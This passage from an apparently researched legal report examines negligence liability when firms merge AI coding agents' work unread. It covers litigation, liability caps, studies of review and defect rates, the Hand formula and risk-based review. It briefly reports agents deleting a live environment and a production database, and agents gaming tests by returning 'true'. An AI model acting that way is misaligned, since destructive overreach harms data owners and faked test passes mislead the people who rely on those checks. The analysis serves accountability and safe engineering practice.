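The computer trespass claim would be hard to repeat in the clinic case. CrowdStrike allegedly knew that it was sending code to a customer that had refused automatic updates. The scheduling company did not know that its update would delete photographs, because nobody had read it. Skipping review can therefore help a firm defend against a claim that requires knowledge, even though it weakens the firm's defence to negligence.

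The contract probably affects the final sum more than any of these rulings. It limits each side's liability and excludes "indirect, incidental, punitive, or consequential damages", according to a CrowdStrike filing that CRN quotes. CrowdStrike's lawyer says that whatever survives will be worth "single-digit millions of dollars". Delta puts its net loss at about $500 million, so the cap would leave it with less than 2% of that. But PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Faces 'Daunting' Legal Battles Beyond Potential Delta Suit* reports that a finding of gross negligence or wilful misconduct could void the cap. A Georgia statute defines gross negligence as failing to take even the care that every person of common sense, "however inattentive", takes. That is why Delta emphasizes the single test computer. A debate about the ideal amount of testing would help CrowdStrike, because falling short of the ideal is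 at most ordinary negligence, which would leave the cap in place.

The case has not reached trial. CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the three months to 30 April 2026 describes it as in discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. The same report lists $18.1 million of expenses from the incident and related matters in that quarter, after insurance, which is more than CrowdStrike's lawyer says Delta's whole claim is worth.

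Airline passengers whose flights were delayed or cancelled in the outage have had less success suing CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed the dismissal in May without giving reasons. The lower court relied on a federal statute that bars state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) explained. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people who are not party to a software contract would fare in another industry.

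Insurers have covered some of the losses. United Airlines says all but one of its cyber insurers paid for its outage losses, and it is suing the other for $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). This kind of insurance compensates the customer whether or not anyone was careless.

### What a contract can exclude

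Most business software comes with terms like those in Delta's contract. CrowdStrike's current standard terms, which are not the ones Delta signed, exclude liability for lost revenue and lost data, whatever the legal basis of the claim and even if the loss was foreseeable. They cap other liability at the fees for the product over the subscription term. CrowdStrike promises that its products will work without errors, but the customer's only remedy is a correction or a partial refund. If the scheduling company used similar wording, the clinic could prove that the merge was careless and still receive no more than its subscription fees.

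A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so the scheduling company's agreement with the clinic cannot cap what either patient recovers. The company could try to make patients accept a disclaimer when they install the app. In England that would fail for the injured patient, because no business can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. In California, *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a case about a hospital, makes such disclaimers invalid for services of public importance. The company may instead ask the clinic to indemnify it against patients' claims, which changes who finally pays but does not affect the patients' rights.

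American courts usually enforce caps on liability for financial loss between businesses unless the supplier's conduct was much worse than careless. New York's highest court held in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) that neither an exclusion nor a cap protects a grossly negligent supplier, but it defined gross negligence as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing", which is harder to prove than gross negligence under Georgia's test. The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though it can limit them for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. How careless a supplier must be in releasing work without review before the cap fails can therefore depend on which law governs the contract.

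English courts ask instead whether the term was reasonable when the parties agreed it, at least where the supplier is excluding liability for negligence or relying on its own standard terms. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a software error led a council to miscalculate a local tax. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 while carrying £50 million of insurance, and the courts refused to enforce the cap. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract. A small clinic that clicked through standard terms would have a better argument against a cap than an airline with its own legal department.

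Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks contract is the best way for the parties to a deal to divide foreseeable risks, and imagines AI systems negotiating the terms. A vendor might accept far more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital, and the contract could include compensation for outsiders. In return, AI companies would be protected from negligence claims. One reader replied that this leaves open the central problem of what a careless developer owes an injured person who never agreed to anything. The reply seems right about the two patients. Ball's proposal is more convincing for the clinic, which could at least demand better terms or change suppliers.

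### Should the duty be wider?

Ramakrishnan thinks the economic loss rule produces the wrong result when a model behaves like a human wrongdoer. In Ramakrishnan's example, a famous stock trader's parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the market, and a listener loses money trading on them. The trader owes the listener nothing. Under the present rule, a developer that carelessly releases a model that defrauds people is in the same position, because each has caused a stranger pure economic loss.

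The proposed remedy is a duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did it. It would cover fraud and the outrageous infliction of emotional distress. Ramakrishnan offers several arguments for this duty. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and those governments may have regulated less as a result. Courts have created new wrongs before when the law fell behind ordinary moral views, as with invasion of privacy. They have also been more willing to protect people from financial loss when one side depends heavily on the other's care. And a developer makes the agent that commits the fraud, whereas an employer only hires the employee, yet New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who defrauded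 an outsider. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic.

The main objection is Cardozo's worry that liability would become indeterminate, which applies more strongly to AI developers than to accountants. A faulty audit misleads the readers of one set of accounts, whereas a single flaw in a model could cause losses in every conversation its copies have, potentially with millions of people. Ramakrishnan rejects several broader duties for this reason. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress could make developers liable for retiring a model to which users had grown attached. A general duty not to enable fraud could make a programmer liable for teaching coding to a teenager who later stole money online. Even for fraud by the model itself, Ramakrishnan is confident only about a duty to victims whose reliance was reasonable.

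Those limits answer much of the objection where the victim dealt with the agent directly, because the claimants are the people it deceived and the damages are what they lost. They would work less well if courts extended the duty to sabotage or the destruction of data. An agent that disabled an airline's computers would also cause losses to passengers, hotels and suppliers, and courts could not use reasonable reliance to decide who could sue.

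The proposal would help the owner of the photographs as little as it would help the clinic, because a human programmer who wrote an overzealous clean-up step would be careless rather than criminal. The deletion of PocketOS's database comes closer to qualifying, since a contractor who knowingly wiped a client's live data without permission could well have committed a crime. A court would have to decide whether the agent's conduct was more like deliberate destruction or a clumsy mistake, and any contract between PocketOS and the toolmaker could still limit the damages. Ramakrishnan suggests narrower duties for other companies in the supply chain, perhaps limited to gross negligence or recklessness. If courts treated deployers that way, a firm that released an agent's work unread would be liable to outsiders for this kind of financial loss only if skipping the review was grossly negligent or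 reckless.

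## How well do people check agents' work, and what does checking cost?

A court deciding whether a firm was careless to skip a review will want to know how often agents' work is wrong, how many of the errors a reviewer would have caught, and what the review would have cost. Researchers have begun to measure all three for software, mostly by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting to be merged.

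### More code and thinner review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written. The number of changes had tripled but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

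| At the company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while roughly doubling the number approved without comment. This suggests that reviewers handled the extra changes by reading less. But a missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add.

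The company did not revert (undo) a larger share of its changes than before. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss many defects and incidents. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, so the clean-up step that erased a patient's photographs in the clinic case would not show up in such figures until the patient complained. It might not show up even then, because programmers often patch a fault instead of reverting the whole change. The company may also have given its agents the safer tasks.

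Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, but releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as review. If they are right, delayed releases are part of the burden of reviewing everything, and a firm could say so in court. Their data can't show how many of the delayed changes deserved release, because they could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

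Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found a recorded review for 71% of agent-written pull requests in public projects, a slightly higher share than for human-written ones in the same projects. But agents alone carried out 58% of those reviews, so a human took part in a recorded review of only about 30% of all the agent-written pull requests. Some maintainers may have read a change without recording it.

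*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For "fleet operators", the accounts that submit changes in bulk, the rate fell below 30%. Ordinary programmers who use agents therefore seem to have their work reviewed about as often as anyone else, and a small number of very heavy users account for much of the shortfall. People reviewed only about 50% of those heavy users' changes in early 2024, before agents were in use.

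Programmers have long skipped reviewing one another's work, too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests in five projects. Those projects were stricter with agents' work. Among changes that nobody but the author had approved, 61% of the human-written ones were merged anyway, usually by the author, compared with 12% of the agent-written ones.

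However, riskier changes do not always get more scrutiny. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source changes made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review, and contributors who had written little of the project's code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than its core members. If reviewers matched scrutiny to risk, they would check these contributors' changes more carefully.

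### How often agents' code is wrong

Most of the evidence on correctness comes from benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. Other researchers later wrote stricter tests for the same problems. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined the published results of 39 agents and found that 18.6% of the fixes that passed the original tests (2,682 of 14,446) failed the stricter ones.

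The scheduling company in the clinic case relied on passing test results, which show only that the code does what somebody thought to test for.

The 18.6% figure probably overstates the rate of harmful defects. The stricter tests are based on the official fix, and some require behaviour that was never requested in the original problem report. Shen and colleagues examined 55 wrong fixes closely and found that 32 might have failed for this reason. Discounting the overall figure in the same proportion would bring it below 10%, although all 55 fixes came from a single project, the Django web framework. There is also no comparable figure for human programmers, whose fixes might fail the stricter tests too.

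Data from real projects suggest that agents' code may be no worse than people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that developers reverted commits by the agent Claude Code 32% less often than human commits. When a person fixed a bug in a file, an agent had made the previous change to that file less often than expected from agents' share of the work, and Claude Code had done so only a third as often as expected. This evidence is indirect, because the last person or agent to change a file did not necessarily introduce the bug. Still, these numbers would make it difficult for a claimant to argue that agents' code is inherently more dangerous than human code.

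Firms that sell checking tools publish more alarming figures, and they have an obvious interest in doing so. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported in December 2025 that changes written with AI contained 1.7 times as many issues as changes written by humans, but it counted issues of every kind, most of them harmless. Veracode, which sells security testing, reported in 2025 that 45% of the code samples it collected from over 100 models contained a security flaw, but it had chosen tasks prone to such flaws. Neither figure is a defect rate for ordinary work.

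*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the trade publication LeadDev, covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Even if that figure is right, it is a share of organisations, not of changes, so a firm with one outage in 50,000 merges would count the same as a firm with one in ten.

### What human reviewers catch

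The classic figure for human review comes from Michael Fagan of IBM, who reported in 1976 that formal inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began (cited in Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026). Those inspections involved a trained moderator, written checklists and a face-to-face meeting, and someone had to verify every correction before the code moved on. Today, a colleague usually reads the change on a screen when there is time. Few firms would pay for Fagan's version now, so 80% is best treated as an upper limit for current review.

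Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark from 1,000 changes in public projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. They took half of the bugs from reviewers' comments before the merge and the other half from repairs made afterwards. Their figure of 50% for the bugs that humans alone catch therefore follows from how they chose the sample and doesn't measure how well people review. Their estimate that humans and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% has the same weakness, because it counts every bug from reviewers' comments as caught.

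The best AI reviewer, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 64.2% of the bugs that had got past human review but missed about 20% of those that human reviewers had caught. Using both kinds of reviewer would therefore have caught more bugs than using either alone, at least among bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

Longer changes are harder to check. In the same benchmark, the odds that an AI reviewer would find the bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the size of the change. Yang and colleagues report that earlier research suggests the same of human reviewers. After the mandate at the company He's team studied, the median AI-written change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. Reviewers there had more changes to read, and the AI-written ones were typically harder to check.

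Experiments on code give less support than one might expect to the common worry that human reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two. Most people ignored this, but those who changed their minds tended to switch to the supposedly human fix.

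Programmers also say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, in which 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If they were still unsure at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. Labelling it as AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

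These attitudes are hard to reconcile with the silent approvals at He's company, unless people distrust agents' work but approve it anyway because the queue is too long. None of the experiments reproduced that pressure. Participants knew researchers were studying their judgment and had only a few pieces of code to consider, while a reviewer at work might have 40 changes waiting, nearly all written by AI. On present evidence, workload and complexity seem to threaten human review more than misplaced trust in AI does.

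AI can still direct a reviewer's attention to the wrong place. Kamalı and colleagues and Yang's team both cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written review comments found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

### What AI reviewers catch, and at what price

AI review has improved so quickly that a firm that decided in early 2026 that it wasn't worth having would need to reconsider by the summer. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the version of Anthropic's best model released in February 2026 listed 47.7% of known bugs among its first five comments, and the version available in July listed 71.9%. A review by the July model cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes on average.

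When the researchers repeated the test on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Finding the others required knowing the rest of the system or running the code, and the AI reviewers rarely ran it. Most commercial software is private, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for the scheduling company.

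Shen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they asked three newer Claude models to judge 90 agent-written fixes that had all passed the original tests. By the researchers' final count, 55 of the fixes were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong fixes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other combination of model and setting accepted less than 45%. False alarms were fairly rare, with 27 in 315 reviews of correct fixes. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs such reviews, but the poor results do not make their product look good.

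The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks differed. Yang's AI reviewer could list five suspicions, so it had more chances to be right than Shen's, which had to decide whether to block the change. Yang's scoring also does not penalise false alarms, and Shen's team chose only wrong fixes that had already passed one set of tests. A firm that lets an AI reviewer approve merges without a human relies on the ability that Shen's team measured.

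An AI reviewer may also miss the same defects as the agent that wrote the code. Developers train their models on much of the same public code, so the models can pick up the same habits and assumptions, especially when they come from the same company. Suppose the agent in the clinic case treated a second reminder as a helpful nudge. A reviewer model that did the same would see that the code sends two reminders as intended and approve it. The code may not show that patients will treat each reminder as an instruction to take a dose. The reviewer may also rely on the author's explanation of the code. Yang's team found cases in which AI reviewers accepted misleading descriptions and comments.

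*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on this problem, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much outside knowledge a bug required. One function estimated a rate by the wrong method. All five reviews by a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code commented on sorting instead and declared the function correct. Detection rates for a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%. With so few functions, the results show only that the problem can occur and that a reviewer from another company does not always solve it.

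A firm gains less from adding AI reviewers when they miss the same bugs. Two reviewers that each miss 28% of bugs should together miss only about 8% if their mistakes are unrelated, but they still miss 28% if their mistakes are the same. When Yang's team used several agents for each review, detection improved by just 4.7% and the cost rose more than fivefold. The way the system combined the agents' findings may partly explain this, but the gain should have been much bigger if the agents' mistakes were unrelated.

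The time people spend on review is harder to establish. A study by He and colleagues found that, after controlling for size, author and month, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge. Much of that time may have been spent waiting, so the finding doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the changes.

Suppose a careful review takes half an hour and a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, so that reading one change costs $50. Reading all 44 changes that a developer at He's company now produces each month would take 22 hours and cost $2,200, while AI reviews at $2.97 each would cost about $130. A firm could reasonably refuse to read everything at that price, but it would find it much harder to justify skipping a $50 review of code that tells patients when to take their medicine.

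### Failures that have come to light

The best-known reports of outages caused by AI coding tools concern Amazon, which disputes them. In December 2025, part of its cloud business, AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reported that an Amazon coding agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that this outage and a second one were "small but entirely foreseeable". In a statement carried in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions.

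The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Giving an agent too much access to a live system is a human mistake, and it is the one that would matter in a negligence suit. But the agent acted on the system directly, as at PocketOS, and nobody had merged a finished change without reading it.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's own account, a person acted on an AI tool's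 output without checking it well enough.

The outages at banks and the US National Security Agency in November 2026 are even weaker evidence. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) links some of them to hurried patches for security flaws that AI had discovered. That does not show that AI also wrote the faulty patches, or that nobody reviewed them.

None of these is a confirmed case of a firm merging an agent's code unread and harming outsiders. Such cases may well exist, but companies seldom disclose who reviewed the change behind an outage, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a person or an agent wrote it.

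So nobody can say how often an unreviewed change causes serious harm. That would require a count of serious incidents and a count of the changes that could have caused them. News reports describe a few incidents but don't give the total number of changes. He's team had nearly 200,000 changes, but their only signs of trouble were reverts and follow-up fixes. Yang's benchmark uses code that already contains a bug, so it measures how likely a reviewer is to find a bug, not how often changes contain bugs or how often those bugs injure people. An average rate would be of limited use anyway, because it would count a new button colour and a rewritten medication reminder equally. A court would learn more from the scheduling company's own records of past faults in its reminder function.

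## How much review does reasonable care require?

The Hand formula is the usual American starting point for deciding whether skipping a review was careless. It comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under the formula, omitting a precaution such as review is careless if the precaution's burden is less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

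### The barge and the formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, its attendant, had left the previous evening. The barge's owner sought compensation, so the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too.

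Earlier decisions had produced no general rule about absent bargees, and Hand thought there could not be one. The care an owner must take depends on the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Hand suggested that algebra might make the idea clearer: the owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. A storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

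American courts use the formula as a guide. The American Law Institute's current Restatement lists the same three factors, but trial judges rarely give jurors the formula and usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a garage worker with one good eye. The worker was no more likely than anyone else to have an accident, but an accident could blind him completely.

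Critics object that the formula looks more precise than it is. Justia's commentary on the case calls it "somewhat misleading" because there are many ways to evaluate each variable, and Hand conceded in a later case that the factors mostly can't be measured. A moral objection is that a firm that weighs its own savings against a stranger's injury is trading away someone else's safety. Juries can punish that severely. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), jurors heard that Ford had known of cheap fixes for a dangerous fuel tank and awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The formula also values injuries in money, so a low-paid patient's lost earnings count for less than a surgeon's. These are good reasons not to decide a case by the formula alone, but weaker reasons not to use it to choose which changes to review.

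### A worked example

*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI and counts human oversight as part of the burden. In a hypothetical example, a change has a 2% chance of containing a serious defect, which would cost $10,000 on average, so the expected loss is $200. A review costs $60 and catches 60% of defects.

| Change | Expected loss before review | Loss the review prevents | Cost of the review |
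|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a $10,000 loss | $200 | $120 | $60 |
| The same change, after a test that catches half the defects | $100 | $60 | $60 |
| Cosmetic change with a 0.1% chance of a $1,000 loss | $1 | $0.60 | $60 |

In the first row, omitting the review is careless because the firm saves $60 by exposing others to $120 of expected loss. In the second row, an automated test with an assumed cost of $1 prevents $100 of expected loss, so a firm would have almost no excuse for omitting it. Once the test has run, human review would cost about as much as it saves. Reviewing the cosmetic change would cost 100 times what it saves.

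The second row also assumes that the test and the reviewer catch defects independently, so the reviewer finds 60% of whatever the test missed. If the reviewer finds everything the test finds and only a little more, the review adds $20 of protection. If the reviewer is good at finding the defects the test misses, the review adds as much as $100. A firm that wants to rely on its tests therefore needs to know which kinds of defect they miss.

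The calculation also depends on other assumptions. The $60 must cover the cost of delay as well as the reviewer's time, and the $10,000 must include harm to outsiders as well as the firm's own losses. The reviewer must be as good at finding expensive defects as cheap ones. The 2% must be what a reasonable firm would have estimated before the release, because defects seem more likely in hindsight.

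The result changes greatly when a defect can cause bodily injury. If a double dose in the clinic case would cause $500,000 of harm, the same $60 review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of such a defect was greater than 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 2,500 if the existing tests caught half of such defects. Few programmers would promise that a newly rewritten medication reminder had a lower chance of such a defect.

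The same comparison applies to each extra step of a review. In the evenly balanced case, a $10 review of the riskiest function might catch 20% of the remaining defects and prevent $20 of loss. Reading the rest would cost another $50 and prevent only $40, so the firm should stop after the first step. Reasonable care therefore requires proportional review, which doesn't have to mean that a human reads every line.

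### Sorting changes by risk

A firm can review changes in proportion to risk only if it knows which ones are risky. Finding out is cheap. The web-hosting company Vercel describes its method in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. For about five cents, an AI classifier labels each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, security, infrastructure, login systems or data integrity count as high risk and always go to a person.

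During Vercel's experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped review and the company reverted none of them, while it reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Reviewers also reached large high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Skipping review of low-risk changes may therefore have improved the review of high-risk ones.

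These results would not justify skipping review of the medication reminder. With only 671 changes, the true revert rate could be as high as 0.6%, which is 30 times the 1-in-5,000 chance that would justify reading the reminder code. The classifier also failed to flag about 7% of the changes affecting data integrity. Human review did not catch every defect either. The classifier flagged the one change that caused an incident and had to be reverted, but a person approved it.

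Meta does something similar on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. A statistical model scores each change for risk. In the researchers' example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. The other 40% would go unflagged, so Meta adds other controls. An AI reviewer must rate a change as safe with high confidence. One of Meta's coding agents follows standard instructions for each type of task, and its changes can skip human review only if that type has caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Meta also limits how many such changes can go through in a day.

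Changes that went through Meta's system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Most of that difference is probably because the system selects the safest changes. The figure still shows that Meta can identify low-risk work, which makes it harder for a large software company to argue that nobody could have known the reminder function was riskier than a new button colour.

### When other safeguards can replace reading

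Tests make a harmful release less likely. Staged release, restricted permissions and easy reversal mostly limit the damage. Any of these measures can reduce the expected loss enough that reviewing the work would cost more than it saves, but each works only against some kinds of harm.

In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) would leave agents' code unread only where a check is easy to run, runs often and is hard to fake. The last condition is difficult to meet. Justin McCarthy (2026), technology chief of the security software company StrongDM, reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the company's agents passed narrow tests by writing code that simply returned "true". StrongDM now keeps many of its test scenarios outside the code the agents work on, and has built replicas of services such as Slack and Google Drive so that it can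 run thousands of scenarios an hour. Such tests can catch problems that a reader would miss, but they would miss the double reminder unless a scenario covered it.

If a firm stages a release by sending an update to 1% of its customers first, a fault that crashes computers will show up quickly and affect few people, as Delta argues about the CrowdStrike update. But a fault that nobody notices will pass through every stage. The scheduling company would learn of the double reminder only when a patient complained or got hurt. Even if that happened in the first stage, staging would have limited how many patients were exposed without preventing the first injury.

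**Restricted permissions.** A medication app does not need to delete photographs. If the company had built the app without access to them, the clean-up step could not have erased them, even if nobody had read the code. Permissions matter even more when an agent acts directly on a live system, as at PocketOS. The most useful precautions there would have been denying the agent permission to delete the database, or keeping a backup it could not access.

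Reasonable care calls for more review when a mistake can't be undone, as with an overdose, than when a firm can fix it in minutes at almost no cost, as with a bad page layout. *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, from the software consultancy Atomic Object, describes a team that always has a person review changes to the structure of its data, partly because those are the hardest to correct later. For agents that take irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends asking a person to confirm high-impact steps beforehand, while the agent continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

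Reading therefore matters most when the harm would be serious, hard to notice and impossible to reverse. The double reminder fits that description, and so would an error in a dosage calculation, even one that changed a single line.

### Can a whole industry be careless?

The scheduling company might reply that other firms also merge agents' code without reading it. Hand addressed a similar argument 15 years before the barge case, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. A radio forecast had predicted strong winds, but neither tug had a working receiver. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing an earlier, milder forecast. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, yet only one towing company supplied them to its tugs.

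Hand held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "courts must in the end say what is required". Following industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not a complete defence. It can still count for a lot. In the barge case, Hand left open whether custom might allow bargees to go ashore at night. Courts also give custom more weight when they judge professions such as medicine.

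The software industry has no settled custom for reviewing agents' work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 14% said they had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figures are only a rough guide. But they would make it hard for a firm to prove that the industry customarily releases agents' code without anyone reading it, and Hand treated a similar split among tug owners as a reason to side with the more careful owners.

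Anthropic's agents write much of its code. An AI reviewer checks nearly every change, with a deeper review for large or complex ones, but approval is "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The team that builds its coding agent has since adopted human approval based on risk, InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports. A claimant could cite this to argue that even a company with strong reason to trust its own agents considers some human review worthwhile.

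StrongDM has gone furthest in the other direction, with a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Under *The T.J. Hooper*, how common that rule is among competitors does not settle whether it is careless. A court would have to decide whether the company's testing with scenarios and replicas prevents about as much harm as reading the code would, at least for the riskiest code. The company sells software that controls who can enter its customers' systems, so a serious defect could do great damage. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient score on such tests, and McCarthy gives no defect rates that a court could compare with those of reviewed code.

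Osmani describes a less successful attempt by Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, who ran an automated coding operation for about four months without anyone looking at the code. A major failure followed, and finding its cause took painstaking manual debugging. One anecdote cannot settle how much review is reasonable, but a firm that stops reading its code also risks losing the knowledge it needs to limit the harm when something breaks.

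*The T.J. Hooper* can also count against firms that rely only on human readers. AI review is new, available and inexpensive, much like the radio receiver in 1928. Yang and colleagues measured its cost at about $3 a change. In the first row of the table, an AI reviewer that caught only a third of defects would prevent about $67 of expected loss for that $3. On those figures, omitting AI review would be harder to defend than omitting human review.

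### How policies and guidance become evidence

Claimants will look in the firm's own documents for evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Negligence & AI*, the litigator Elizabeth Och (2026) expects courts to work out the standard of care from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. She warns that lawyers can use an ambitious AI policy against the firm that wrote it. If the scheduling company's policy promised that a programmer would read every change to medication features, the patient's lawyer would show the jury that promise and the record showing that nobody read the change before it was merged.

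A breach of internal policy does not automatically prove negligence, because a firm may aim higher than the law requires. American courts generally treat such policies as evidence of the standard of care, not as the standard itself. If policies set the standard, firms would be safest without one. A firm also cannot lower the standard by writing a lax policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that what a reasonable firm would have foreseen is an objective question, which the defendant's own document does not settle. Och advises firms to adopt a policy that is realistic, varies with risk and that they can show they follow. For the scheduling company, a short rule requiring a person to read every change to medication features would be more useful than a promise to read everything.

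Risk scores are likely to be especially damaging evidence. *Operational Agency* notes that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply the estimates of probability and loss that the Hand formula needs, and that claimants could obtain these assessments in discovery. If a classifier had labelled the reminder change high risk and the company had merged it unread, the company could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. This might tempt some firms not to measure risk at all, but a classifier costs a few cents a change, so a court could easily find that a firm was careless not to use one.

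Records can help a firm too. Bloomberg Law's *'Vibecoding' Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) quotes lawyers who advise companies to document how they used AI to write software, so they can later show they took reasonable security precautions. Vercel says that when it required human approval for everything, 52% of approvals had no documentation. Its classifier now records a reason for every label. In court, a written explanation of why a change seemed safe would usually be stronger evidence than an approval someone clicked in a few seconds.

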